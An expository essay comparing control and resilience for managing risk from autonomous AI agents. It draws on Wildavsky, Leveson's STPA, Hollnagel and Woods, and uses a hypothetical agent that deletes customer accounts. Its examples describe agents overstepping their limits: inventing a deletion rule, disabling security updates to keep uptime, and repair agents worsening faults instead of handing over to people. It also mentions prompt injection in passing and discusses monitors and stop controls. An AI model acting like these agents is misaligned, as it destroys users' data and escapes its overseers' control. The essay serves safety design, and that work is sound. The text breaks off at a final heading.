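# Resilience versus control in managing risk from autonomous systems: what the distinction means for organisational design

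## What resilience and control mean

Organisations that give work to autonomous systems (machines or programs that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one) can manage the risk in two broad ways. Control means keeping a system's behaviour within set limits through design, permissions and supervision. Resilience is the capacity to absorb unexpected behaviour, keep essential work going, recover and adapt. The distinction comes from older debates about nuclear reactors, medicines and natural disasters. It matters for organisational design because every organisation must decide how much money and staff to give each approach, and who may act on their own judgement when something goes wrong.

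### One agent and one database

Suppose a company keeps 200,000 customer records in a single database and lets an AI agent change them. An AI agent is an autonomous system that is built on an AI model and uses tools such as code, files, accounts and networks. This one corrects addresses, closes inactive accounts and merges duplicates. One night it begins to treat any two customers with the same surname and postcode as one person, merging their records and deleting the one left over. Nobody had told it to do this or forbidden it. Married couples who share a surname and postcode are left with one account instead of two.

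Much of the outcome depends on choices the company made months earlier. It could have exercised control by withholding the right to delete, capping the number of merges per hour, or requiring a clerk's signature for each one. It could have used containment, which limits what a system can reach or affect before or during a failure, by letting the agent work on only one region's records at a time. It could also have looked for hazards, the states of a system that can lead to a loss. The worst hazard here would be an agent with the right to delete both the live records and their only backup. Removing that right would not stop the bad merges, but it would protect their reversibility, meaning how fully, how quickly and at what cost people can undo an action's effects.

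Once the merges are running, the company depends on monitoring, in which people or software watch a system's actions for behaviour that needs a response. An alert on a sudden rise in deletions would be enough. Monitoring helps little unless someone also has stop authority, the right to halt a system without further permission. If a night technician must first wake a director, more accounts will disappear before the system is stopped.

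The next morning's work is recovery, which means restoring data, services and trust after harm has occurred. Degraded operation means continuing essential work at a lower level while the usual system is unavailable. For example, the call centre may answer customers from yesterday's read-only copy until the records are restored.

Oversight is the ability of responsible people to understand, approve, correct or stop what a system does. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends human control points that include approving decisions, interrupting a task while it runs, and auditing and reversing actions afterwards. For oversight to be effective, the people at these points need the power to intervene, enough access to understand the situation, the authority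 to act, and procedures to follow (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, 2026). A technician whose screen shows only the number of completed merges, for example, cannot tell when a high number is the result of a serious failure.

### Wildavsky's anticipation and resilience

The best-known version of this distinction, between anticipation and resilience, comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988). His *Anticipation versus Resilience* describes anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind", which tries to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage. Resilience means coping with unanticipated dangers once they have appeared, and learning from them. In his medical examples, a ban on selling certain drugs is anticipation, while an industry able to invent drugs for new diseases is resilience.

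Wildavsky considers anticipation the better strategy only when people know what will happen, when, how and how much, and then act on that knowledge. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of the book, Short (1990) reduces these conditions to two variables: how predictable the change is, and how well people know what to do about it. Wildavsky favours anticipation when both are high. If either is low, he wants more resilience and less anticipation, because prevention may then do more harm than good and use up resources that could have improved safety elsewhere. The company's database provides an example of each combination.

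| Can the company predict the danger? | Does it know what to do? | Strategy Wildavsky's rule favours | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Anticipation | The agent can delete the only backup, so the company removes that right |
| Yes | Only partly | More resilience | Outsiders will plant instructions in customer messages, and filters catch only some of them |
| No | Yes | More resilience | A supplier's update changes the agent's behaviour without warning, and going back to the old version cures it |
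| No | No | Resilience | The agent adopts a rule about surnames and postcodes that no one had imagined |

Wildavsky was thinking of whole societies, for which his conditions are hard to meet. A company knows its own database far better than a government knows the next decade's chemicals, so more of the company's dangers probably belong in the top row than his general preference for resilience would suggest.

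Wildavsky still saw a need for prevention. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written after the Three Mile Island reactor accident, Wildavsky (1979) called the choice between prevention and resilience a matter of balance and said that leaving everything to resilience "would overload capability for response". He proposed guarding against the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealing with the rest as they came. His later book also accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

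Short accepted much of this but thought Wildavsky overstated his case. Short pointed out that redundancy works only if a part and its backup fail independently. If the company's backup sits behind the same password as the live database, one mistake can destroy both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards or systems fail at once because they share a weakness. Short also objected that counting total benefits and harms ignores who suffers the harms. The customers who lost their accounts never agreed to bear that loss so that the company could learn from it.

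### Where the two overlap

Control and anticipation are closely related but not identical. A technician who halts the agent halfway through its run is exercising control over a danger that nobody anticipated. Resilience is also hard to define precisely. *The Rise of Resilience* (Boin, Comfort and Demchak, 2010) describes a range of possible meanings, from preventing something bad, through stopping it from getting worse, to recovering from it. Disaster researchers tend to use the word for what happens after a shock, while students of organisations tend to use it for readiness before one.

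Current definitions of resilience also vary. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, gathered the views of more than 50 experts, who could not entirely agree on a definition. Backup teams used the word to mean restoring what an agent had corrupted or deleted, security teams to mean treating the agent as a new kind of identity, and governance teams to mean proof for regulators. Jenkins and colleagues count prevention as part of resilience, along with preparation, detection, recovery and adaptation. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) cites a narrower scheme by Marchant and Stevens, in which risk analysis and precaution come before the harm, and liability and resilience after it. The narrower definition is more useful to anyone dividing a budget between preventing harm and recovering from it, because it keeps the two separate.

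Even when the terms are defined narrowly, monitoring and containment belong to both approaches. The alert on deletions lets the technician stop the agent, and the recovery team can use the underlying log to see which accounts to restore. Confining the agent to one region limits what it can do and keeps the other regions running. Few advocates of either approach would give up backups or limits on an agent's access.

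They disagree about where money, authority and trust should go. The company can hire another clerk to review proposed merges, or it can pay for regular rehearsals of restoring the database. It can reserve decisions about the agent for a committee that meets before launch, or let whoever is on shift switch the agent off. It also has to decide how many records the agent may change before anyone has seen it do the job well. Wildavsky associated anticipation with slow, central regulation and resilience with quick, decentralised trial and error, so a preference between them is partly a preference about who decides.

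### Three claims that need separate evidence

Someone who argues for resilience may be claiming that full control is unattainable, that resilience deserves more investment, or that resilience can replace oversight. These claims are easy to confuse, but evidence for one does not establish the others.

The claim that full control is unattainable concerns how well prevention works. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that even prevention with a reliability of around 99% is unlikely to guarantee full containment in complex systems of people and technology. If the company's checks catch 99 of every 100 harmful changes and the agent attempts 500 such changes in a year, five get through. Accepting this does not commit anyone to resilience, because the company could instead give the agent less to do. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance is to use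 agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

The claim that resilience deserves more investment is about where the next pound or hour of effort should go. Mengesha finds that the safety policies of leading AI developers concentrate on prevention and rest on the implicit assumption that it will succeed. He says this does not weaken the case for prevention, which he still ranks first for risks to human survival, but that extra effort may now achieve more elsewhere. He argues that preparedness is neglected because its benefits are spread over many parties, while the burden falls on the few who must slow down or keep spare capacity. Something similar can happen inside one company, where the database team does the work of rehearsing and the sales team benefits. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* goes further and recommends resilience as the overarching approach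 to catastrophic AI risk.

The claim that resilience can replace oversight is much stronger, and neither of the other two claims implies it. In the joint guidance of May 2026, for example, the agencies ask organisations to give up some efficiency but no oversight. They tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. In the same closing passage, they call human oversight an essential prerequisite.

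In the database example, even if the company's backups are perfect and every account is restored by morning, an agent with the same rule and the same permissions will delete the same accounts the following night. Gruetzemacher (2026) makes this point about far larger emergencies in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, arguing that lifting containment before removing the threat recreates the conditions that made containment necessary. To prevent a repeat, somebody has to understand what the agent was doing and have the authority to correct it.

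### From detection to learning

A response to harmful behaviour has five steps: detecting, deciding, stopping, restoring and learning. These steps simplify a list that security teams already use. Gruetzemacher's version covers detection, verification, containment, neutralisation and recovery. It closely follows the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's incident lifecycle, which also includes preparation at the start and a review at the end.

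Suppose the agent starts making bad merges at two in the morning and deletes one account a second. An alert at ten past two is detection. Deciding takes longer, because the technician has to rule out an authorised clean-up, and stopping the agent unnecessarily would also do harm. If the agent stops at half past two, it has deleted 1,800 accounts. If nobody had noticed until eight, it would have deleted 21,600. Restoring might take until noon, and it includes apologising to customers as well as copying back data. Learning can take weeks and may go wrong. Boin and colleagues observe that after a crisis the parties involved promote their own versions of what happened, and Jenkins and colleagues warn that an agent that adjusts its behaviour after a mistake may acquire new weaknesses.

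Preparation for the later steps can change how people act in the earlier ones. Gruetzemacher, writing about national emergencies, argues that decision-makers will more readily order a shutdown if they know that the harm from it will be manageable. The same ought to hold for a night technician, who has less reason to hesitate if they know that the clerks can work from a read-only copy for a day. Here spending on resilience makes control easier to exercise, which is a reason to be wary of assuming that the two always compete for money.

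### Why AI agents sharpen the choice

None of this is unique to AI. A careless clerk could also merge the wrong accounts, but would do so more slowly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents' processes can outpace human monitoring, which leaves less time to detect a problem and decide what to do.

Agents also choose their own means. In the agencies' example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. A list of forbidden actions protects only against the shortcuts its writers thought of, so more of the danger falls towards the bottom of Wildavsky's table, where he would rely on resilience.

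Agents also run in many copies. If the company has thirty, each working on a different part of the database at the same speed, it loses 54,000 accounts in half an hour, more than a quarter of its customers. Copies of one model with the same instructions are likely to make the same mistake, so a second copy set to check the first may approve the bad merges. These shared mistakes weaken the case for resilience in a way that speed and ingenuity do not. Wildavsky trusted trial and error because he expected many small, varied trials whose failures would stay separate, and thirty copies of one agent are closer to a single large trial.

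## The case for control: prevent harmful behaviour and keep people in charge

People who favour control would have decided what the agent could do to the customer database before anyone switched the agent on. In *Safety-III*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson traces accidents to inadequate control over hazards. The best remedy, she argues, is to eliminate the hazard from the design. If that is impossible or costs too much, the next best is to make the hazard rarer, and the last is to limit the damage. On this view, a company that doesn't restrict its agents and relies on good backups has gone straight to the last remedy without trying the better ones.

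### When nothing breaks

Engineers have traditionally explained an accident as a chain of failures, in which a sticking valve or a skipped step leads to further failures. They therefore tried to make each part more reliable and to put barriers between one failure and the next. Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), accepts that such failures still matter but argues that they no longer explain enough. A complex system full of software can produce a disaster even when every part works as its designers intended. Software does not wear out, but it can do what its developers meant it to do in a situation where that is dangerous.

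Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Staff were restarting a reactor after a short maintenance stop and warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid everyone believed could not react with the catalyst pellets inside. It did react, and gas built up. An automatic protection system closed the outlet to the flare tower to keep liquid out, which trapped the gas as well. The operators kept adding heat because they thought the reactor was starting too slowly. Pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded, although all the protective equipment had worked as designed until then.

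The bad merges in the customer database are the same kind of problem. The agent, the database and the permissions all worked, so an engineer would find no broken part.

### STAMP: safety as a control problem

In Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a controller is any person or program that acts on something else to keep it within limits. It issues control actions, such as opening a valve or pausing an agent, and receives feedback about the result. It chooses its actions using a process model, its picture of the current state of whatever it controls. This is a set of beliefs in a person and a set of stored values in software. Safety constraints are the limits that controllers have to enforce, such as a maximum reactor pressure. A loss occurs when the parts of the system interact in a way that breaks a constraint.

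Faulty process models explain much of what happened at Moerdijk. The operators expected alarms and pressure swings during a start-up, so these did not worry them, and their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. They also believed ethylbenzene was harmless. This had been correct for the original catalyst, which scientists had tested with it, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. Given what the operators knew, adding heat made sense. The night technician who sees only a count of completed merges has similarly incomplete information.

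Controllers sit in layers, with regulators above companies, managers above operators and operators above machines. Each controller gives instructions to the layer below and receives reports from it. Leveson finds weaknesses in every layer at Moerdijk. Government inspectors mainly checked that the right documents existed. Managers relied on operators to notice anything strange and stop the process, but did not give them the training or information to do it. Operators without the necessary experience wrote the start-up instructions, and no safety engineer reviewed them. The designers had configured the automatic control system for normal running, so it gave little help during a restart. In STAMP, each controller has a responsibility, the authority to carry it out and someone to answer to, so a diagram of the control structure also shows how the organisation is structured.

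In STAMP, Leveson also judges risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints, whereas older methods multiply the probability of a failure by its severity. This suits AI agents, because good estimates of how likely they are to fail are scarce. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against numerical modelling in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, partly because there has never been a catastrophic loss of control from which to estimate a rate. But without a figure for how much safer another control would make the company, a manager with a fixed budget cannot easily compare that control with another rehearsal of the recovery plan.

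### A hazard analysis for an agent that can delete

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies STAMP before anything goes wrong. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides the work into four steps: name the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify the control actions that could be unsafe, and work out why they might happen.

A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the customer database, suppose the loss is that customers lose their accounts. The hazard is that records of active customers are missing from the live database. Customers might never notice this on a quiet Sunday with a good backup, but analysts have to assume the worst conditions, in which customers need their accounts that morning and the backup is unreadable. The handbook warns against naming a cause, such as "the agent malfunctions", as the hazard.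 That would narrow the search too soon, because a clerk's mistake or a badly written instruction could remove the same records. The agent's permission to delete the only backup is a separate hazard that needs its own analysis.

In the control structure, the operations director decides what the agent may do, the technician on duty can pause it, and the agent sends commands to merge and delete records. Suppose the company also installs a gatekeeper, a small program that checks each command before it reaches the database.

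According to the handbook, a control action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give it when it is needed, or give it when it does harm. It may come too early, too late or in the wrong order. An action that lasts for some time may also stop too soon or go on too long. The analyst then turns each unsafe action into a constraint. For the deleting agent, the constraints might look like this, with invented limits.

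| Kind of unsafe action | What could happen | Constraint | Who or what enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The technician does not pause the agent while active accounts are disappearing | The technician must pause the agent within five minutes of an alert | The technician on duty, or the gatekeeper if nobody responds |
| Harmful | The agent deletes an active customer's account as a duplicate | The agent must not delete an account unless surname, postcode and date of birth all match another | The gatekeeper |
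| Mistimed | The agent deletes an account before the backup contains it | Deletion must wait until the backup service confirms that it holds a copy | The gatekeeper and the backup service |
| Wrong duration | A run of deletions continues long after someone should have checked it | Each run must end after 100 deletions unless a clerk renews it | The gatekeeper, then the clerk |

A program should enforce the limit of 100 deletions. At one deletion a second, the agent reaches it in less than two minutes, while the alert in the earlier timeline came after ten. The limit also has to apply to the whole database. If each of thirty copies of the agent had its own limit of 100, together they could delete 3,000 accounts without any copy breaking the rule, and a test of a single agent would not reveal the problem.

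The technician's pause needs the same analysis. It can come too late, or do harm by interrupting a merge halfway and leaving two incomplete records. It can also end too soon if someone restarts the agent before anyone has corrected the rule about surnames and postcodes.

In the last step, analysts look for reasons why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might have no effect. For example, the technician may press the pause button, but the command waits in a queue behind several hundred merges. Carlucci and colleagues did this for a coding agent inside an imaginary AI company, which they pieced together from real developers' public documents. In one unsafe action they identified, the safety team shuts the agent down only after it has produced something harmful. Their possible explanations include two in which nothing has broken: staff see the need to stop the agent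 but the company's decision procedure takes too long, or the warning reaches them late. The exercise shows what the method can find on paper, and the researchers say they have not confirmed that these problems occur in practice.

Before adopting any of the constraints in the table, the company should consider whether the agent needs to delete anything. Hospitals face a similar decision over the tubes that carry drugs, oxygen and liquid food, which staff can misconnect if all the connectors fit each other. A checking policy will prevent some mistakes, and a way to detect and undo wrong connections will prevent some of the harm. Leveson prefers connectors that cannot fit the wrong tube, although universal ones are cheaper. The database equivalent is an agent that marks suspected duplicates and leaves the deleting to a clerk, but this takes up clerks' time.

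This approach also allows for preparing for failure. The handbook includes another kind of constraint, which states what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. In this case, it would require the company to detect missing accounts and restore them before customers lose the use of them. Leveson says the safest solution is usually to have both prevention and a way to reverse the hazard before it does harm.

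### Rules the agent cannot ignore

Writing "never delete an active account" into the instructions of a large language model (LLM) agent is a weak form of control, because the agent itself has to interpret and obey the rule. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose that a checker independent of the agent intercept and check each command. Starting from an adapted version of STPA, they sort actions into those the checker always blocks, those it requires, those it allows, and those a person must confirm. They reserve confirmation for uncertain or high-stakes cases, because people who see too many requests stop paying attention to them.

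Their example is a calendar agent that resolves scheduling clashes. A user has an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails colleagues the reason. A second AI model that screens outgoing email might catch this, or it might not recognise the appointment's title as sensitive. The researchers would instead label the details of each event as private to the people attending it, and block any email that would send them to anyone else.

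They tested the idea in a formal model, using software that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The software quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none when they were in place, and the agent could still create events, move them and notify people. This is a stronger assurance than a filter that usually works, but it covers only a simplified model of an agent with a handful of tools, and it depends on someone labelling the data correctly. The researchers also accept that the rules make the agent less autonomous and less useful. They concentrate on agents with one narrow task because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent, so their approach is less suitable for a company that wants one agent for many jobs.

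### Leveson's quarrel with Safety-II

Much of *Safety-III* attacks two rival schools. One is Safety-II, the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's proposal to define safety by how many things go right rather than how few go wrong. The other is the theory of high-reliability organisations (HROs), which draws lessons from organisations with unusually few accidents.

Leveson first objects that "going right" is too vague to guide anyone. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota while releasing more and more toxic waste, so the number of things going right can rise along with the number going wrong. The company's agent might complete 10,000 merges overnight, and all of them would count as successes unless somebody had defined beforehand what counts as a loss.

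She also accuses both schools, and HRO theorists in particular, of confusing reliability with safety. A gun that fires every time is equally reliable in an empty desert and in a crowded shopping mall, but pulling the trigger is safe only in the desert. An agent that applies the surname-and-postcode rule without error is also reliable, but a manager who tracks its uptime and completion rate is not measuring its safety.

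Her third objection is to learning from success. Hospitals used the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine hundreds of times before a design flaw, combined with gradual changes in how operators worked, caused a massive overdose. In Leveson's account, uneventful use makes people more confident while the risk stays the same. A company that widens an agent's permissions after a month without incidents may be making this mistake. Such a month makes a weekly fault unlikely, but a fault that occurs once a year on average would still leave about 92% of months without incidents.

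The objection about reliability is the most convincing of the three. Leveson's criticism of Hollnagel's vocabulary depends on some unsympathetic readings, such as her example of patients enjoying their hospital meals as something going right, and Hollnagel has his own reasons for studying ordinary work. Her evidence against HRO theory is also weak. She writes that organisations which followed its principles religiously have had some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years, and cites the inquiries into the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Yet her other 2026 paper describes managers at Texas City who did not listen to reports of safety problems, which is nearly the opposite of what HRO theorists recommend.

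Her own position also contains a tension. She agrees with the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen that organisations in search of efficiency drift towards the edge of safe operation, and adds that they can usually find that edge only by crossing it. This sounds much like Wildavsky's trial and error. She proposes analysing the hazards first and using the accidents that still happen to correct the analysis, which is sensible but concedes that the analysis will sometimes be wrong.

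### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes one part of the case for control, human oversight, a legal duty. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and override or reverse its output. They must also have a stop button or similar control that halts the system in a safe state. A button that left records in the customer database half merged would not meet this requirement.

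These duties correspond closely to the feedback, process model and control actions in Leveson's control loop. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, moves closer to the gatekeeper approach by calling, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that the system cannot override and for overseers with the competence, training and authority to do the job.

Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this. The lawmakers evidently saw no conflict between keeping people in charge and preparing for faults.

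Neither article applies yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the oversight duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, it starts on 2 August 2028. Article 15 follows the same timetable, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties together, by 16 months for Annex III and 12 for Annex I. According to its preamble, the reason was that technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. An agent that only tidies customer records would probably not count as high-risk. Even where the duties apply, they cannot ensure that an overseer with a stop button presses it in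 time.

### The hazards nobody lists

The rule about duplicates in the table fails for twins who live together. They share a surname, a postcode and a date of birth, so the gatekeeper would let the agent delete one twin's record. The company can add first names to the rule, but sooner or later the new version will fail for another pair of customers.

Many resilience engineers regard this as normal in any complex system. They argue that the design is always incomplete and that the people who run the system fill the gaps by adapting how they work. These adaptations usually add to safety and occasionally contribute to an accident, but investigators tend to notice them only after an accident. Those who favour control see this reliance on improvisation as dangerous in itself and as a sign that the designers left a hazard uncontrolled.

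The two sides disagree most about how well anyone can predict how a system's parts will interact. Defenders of control argue that engineers know the design because they made it, and can usually work out its consequences. This is more plausible for a chemical plant than for an agent whose underlying model learned its behaviour from data. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) lists whether STAMP can be useful for AI systems among its open questions, and warns that the more detailed an analysis becomes, the more easily people will mistake passing it for being safe.

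STPA cannot guarantee that its users have thought of everything. The *STPA Handbook* describes its four categories of unsafe control action as provably complete, but this means only that any unsafe command will fall into one of them. Analysts still have to think of the particular cases, such as the twins. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards. They also describe how sound controls might weaken through a series of reasonable decisions. Staff grant exceptions to the permissions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The number of changes to review grows while the number of reviewers stays the same. Then the company installs a new model while the monitors are still set up for the old one.

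Foresight can still achieve a good deal. Leveson reports a comparison of STPA and HAZOP at a fertiliser plant. HAZOP is an established method in which experts search a design for possible deviations from normal operation. The HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed a design flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team, which also knew nothing of the fire, used STPA and found the flaw with less than half the people and time. This is a single case reported by Leveson, who developed STPA, and she says that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning. Also, unlike an AI agent, the plant's software did not choose how to carry out its task.

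### Leaving people able to cope

Leveson has another answer to the objection that does not depend on listing every hazard. She argues in *Safety-III* that good design must leave people able to deal with what the designers missed. Borrowing again from Rasmussen, she sets three requirements: people must be able to tell that something is wrong, get accurate information about the state of the system in time to use it, and have an effective action available.

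In 2011, a tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The operators were highly trained and tried to respond, but without electricity they lost their instruments and much of their ability to control the reactors. Leveson argues that an organisation cannot become resilient simply by hiring adaptable people. Hospitals, for example, install backup generators rather than expecting nurses to improvise without power.

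Under the three requirements, the night technician needs an alert that reports unusual deletions, a screen that lists the accounts the agent is removing, and a way to pause the agent and undo the merges. The list lets the technician see that half the accounts belong to married couples. The pause must work even if the agent's own servers have stopped responding. None of this requires anyone to have predicted the rule about surnames and postcodes.

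Leveson writes that "resilience will always be limited", because designers cannot provide unlimited information or a means of controlling everything. She uses the word to mean a system's ability to maintain its safety constraints when something unplanned happens, which makes resilience a product of good control. Wildavsky used it more broadly, to include suffering some harm and learning from it.

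### The organisation this view implies

A company that took this view would do much of its safety work and spending before launch. Managers and customers' representatives would decide which losses are unacceptable, and safety specialists would analyse how the agent could cause them. Leveson does not think front-line workers should be responsible for anticipating accidents, although she wants specialists to work with them. A named person or program would enforce each constraint, and each set of permissions would have an owner who keeps it up to date.

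AI developers' public documents often don't say who holds these powers. When Carlucci and colleagues examined published safety frameworks and related material, they found four important control actions that nobody was named as having the authority to take, including pausing or restricting a system. The documents identified someone who could expand a deployment but nobody who could reduce it. The companies may have assigned these roles without saying so publicly. In the database company, the operations director would be responsible for the agent's permissions, the technician on duty would have the authority to stop it, and whoever could widen the permissions would have a counterpart who could narrow them.

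The analysis would also have to stay current. Moerdijk shows the danger of relying on a test of an old catalyst, and a new version of the agent's model would be an equally good reason to review the analysis. Managers would reward staff for reporting problems. Leveson cites schemes in other industries that rewarded the groups with the fewest accidents. People then hid minor incidents, and serious accidents increased.

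All this makes the company slower to adopt agents and leaves it with less capable ones. Doshi and colleagues accept that in some high-stakes settings it may be right to give agents very little autonomy, or none. For the customer database, the company might end up with an agent that corrects addresses on its own, proposes merges for a clerk to approve, and has no permission to delete anything.

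## The case for resilience: expect surprises and prepare to recover

Even an agent that only proposes merges, and leaves the deleting to a clerk, will eventually do something the company did not plan for. For example, a supplier might change how it formats postcodes, leading the agent to propose 3,000 merges in a morning and the clerk to start approving them unread. Resilience engineers study how organisations keep working through such events, and they would spend more of the company's money on the people, practice and spare capacity needed for recovery.

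### Why most things go right

Hollnagel criticises safety managers for studying failure and taking success for granted. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) defines Safety-I as the view that safety means as few things as possible going wrong. If a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, a Safety-I manager investigates the one failure and learns nothing from the other 9,999. Supporters of Safety-II want to know why those attempts succeeded even though conditions varied.

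Proponents of resilience argue that work usually goes well because people constantly adjust. Doctors and nurses work around missing equipment, tired colleagues and patients with several illnesses at once, and no procedure covers every combination. Occasional accidents happen when these same adjustments combine badly, so a manager who forbids all adjustment also loses the successes it produces.

Suppose the company's clerks used to merge duplicates by hand. Their written procedure told them to merge "obvious duplicates", and over the years they had learned to check first names and to ring the customer when in doubt. Nobody wrote this down because nothing went wrong. The company then gave the agent only the written procedure, so the agent made up its own rule about surnames and postcodes. Watching the clerks for a day might have revealed the problem.

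Hollnagel and colleagues want organisations to do this routinely. They would choose which events to study more by frequency than by severity, since small, frequent problems are easier to understand and fix. They would still search for causes, and they describe the two views as complementary. Leveson replies that what they call Safety-I bears little resemblance to anything safety engineers have done for at least 70 years.

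Hollnagel and colleagues treated adjustments as a resource, but they were writing about people, who usually know what a task is for. It is less clear whether an agent's adjustments should count. The agent's rule was also an adjustment to an incomplete instruction, and it deleted people's accounts. Safety-II therefore gives the company a good reason to let clerks and technicians adapt around the agent, but a much weaker reason to let the agent improvise.

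### Four abilities

According to Hollnagel (2017), to perform resiliently an organisation must be able to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate. In an earlier version, Hollnagel (2010) asks for these four abilities at every level, from the front line to the board.

Responding means dealing with disturbances as they happen, expected or not. The technician pauses the agent and the call centre switches to yesterday's copy. Monitoring means tracking short-term developments and threats, and revising the organisation's picture of its risks. The company would watch the number of deletions, the clerks' backlog and the time since anyone last tested the backup, because the last two can grow for weeks before an account disappears.

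Learning requires a correct understanding of what happened and why. A company that responds well but does not learn will keep having to restore the same accounts. Anticipating means looking further ahead, to long-term threats and opportunities. Somebody should ask what will happen when the supplier retires the agent's model next year, or when the last clerk who remembers the manual method leaves.

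Wildavsky treated anticipation as the alternative to resilience, while Hollnagel treats it as part of resilience. The difference is smaller than it looks, because Hollnagel wants the organisation to think ahead about changes that could leave it unable to cope, without having to predict particular dangers.

### Running out of room

David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, focuses on what happens when people have no adjustments left to make. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016), he defines resilience as the opposite of brittleness, a sudden collapse in performance when events push a system beyond what it can handle. Graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch at that point by bringing in new resources, relationships and priorities, as hospital emergency departments do after a mass-casualty accident.

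The theory assumes that resources are always finite and conditions keep changing, so any unit, whether a person, a team or a piece of software, can adapt only so far. A unit reaches saturation when current demands have used up its whole range of responses. Before that point, it may appear to be working well because it is still coping, even if it has too little capacity left for the demands ahead. No unit can keep enough in reserve for every surprise, so each one depends on neighbouring units to detect that it is struggling and provide extra capacity in time.

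A hypothetical example shows why the timing matters. The night technician can investigate 12 alerts an hour, and a fault starts producing 20, so the backlog grows by eight an hour. A colleague who works at the same speed needs an hour to arrive. If the technician calls at once, eight alerts are waiting when the colleague arrives, and together they clear the backlog in two hours. If the technician works alone for three hours before calling, 32 are waiting and clearing them takes eight hours. Fire commanders face the same problem, because by the time they are certain they need another crew, it is too late to send for one.

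Woods describes three ways a system loses this ability. In decompensation, trouble spreads faster than people can organise a response, as it did during the technician's three hours alone. In working at cross-purposes, each group does its own job well but makes another group's job harder. For example, the database team pauses the agent, and the sales team restarts it because a campaign needs a clean mailing list. In the third, people keep using outdated approaches and explain away evidence that the world has changed. Woods gives the example of NASA, which discounted signs that the system was operating well outside its limits before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

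He also thinks that systems are generally more brittle than the people in charge realise, because staff quietly make up for the weaknesses. Managers under pressure to produce more can then cut the resources staff were using to cope. An agent makes this easy because, once it handles the merging, four of the five clerks look unnecessary. Those four are also the people who could have restored the accounts by hand.

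### Agents that misbehave and agents that repair

Woods (2025), in *Risks Out-of-Control*, applies these ideas to AI agents. He expects agents to misbehave as people delegate more authority to more capable software, and the consequences to grow with the software's capability. He traces the concern to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines. Such a machine takes the right action for the world in its model, but cannot detect whether the model matches the actual world. This is very close to Leveson's account of faulty process models. Leveson would use that account to design better constraints and feedback, while Woods puts more weight on people's ability to notice the mismatch and rethink the situation as it unfolds.

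Much of Woods's argument concerns coordination. He wants designers to study how automation helped or hindered in past incidents, and to test whether people and agents can still work together when something interrupts them. People would keep track of which agents are running and with what authority, and change that arrangement as conditions change. Displays would show them what each agent is about to do, and they would act before anyone is overloaded. Some of this still needs research. Woods says the displays exist only as custom examples, without tools that work at scale.

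Adding an agent to fix the problems that other agents cause introduces new failures. Woods cites a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents in which automatic protections against failure sometimes failed themselves and complicated the crew's response. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects something similar in software. He was answering Boris Tane, who has started a company on the premise that agents should respond first when a service breaks and call a person only when they encounter something new.

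Hochstein accepts that the agents will fix many incidents, but to do so they need permission to change live systems without asking. He predicts that one day they will meet a fault they cannot handle and, instead of calling for help, will try to repair it and make it worse. People will arrive late and have to understand both the original fault and the failed repairs, perhaps while agents are still at work. Hochstein gives no example of this happening. He bases the prediction partly on a talk by OpenAI about security incidents in which agents had pursued their goals in ways no colleague would.

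This could happen to the customer database. Suppose a repair agent detects that accounts are disappearing and copies last night's backup over the live records. The married couples' accounts reappear, but every address change customers made today is lost. The merging agent is still running and starts deleting those couples' accounts again. A technician who joins at this point would want a single switch that pauses both agents and a chronological log of what each one did. It would also help if the company had limited the repair agent to one or two attempts before it had to hand over.

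### Why capable models still surprise people

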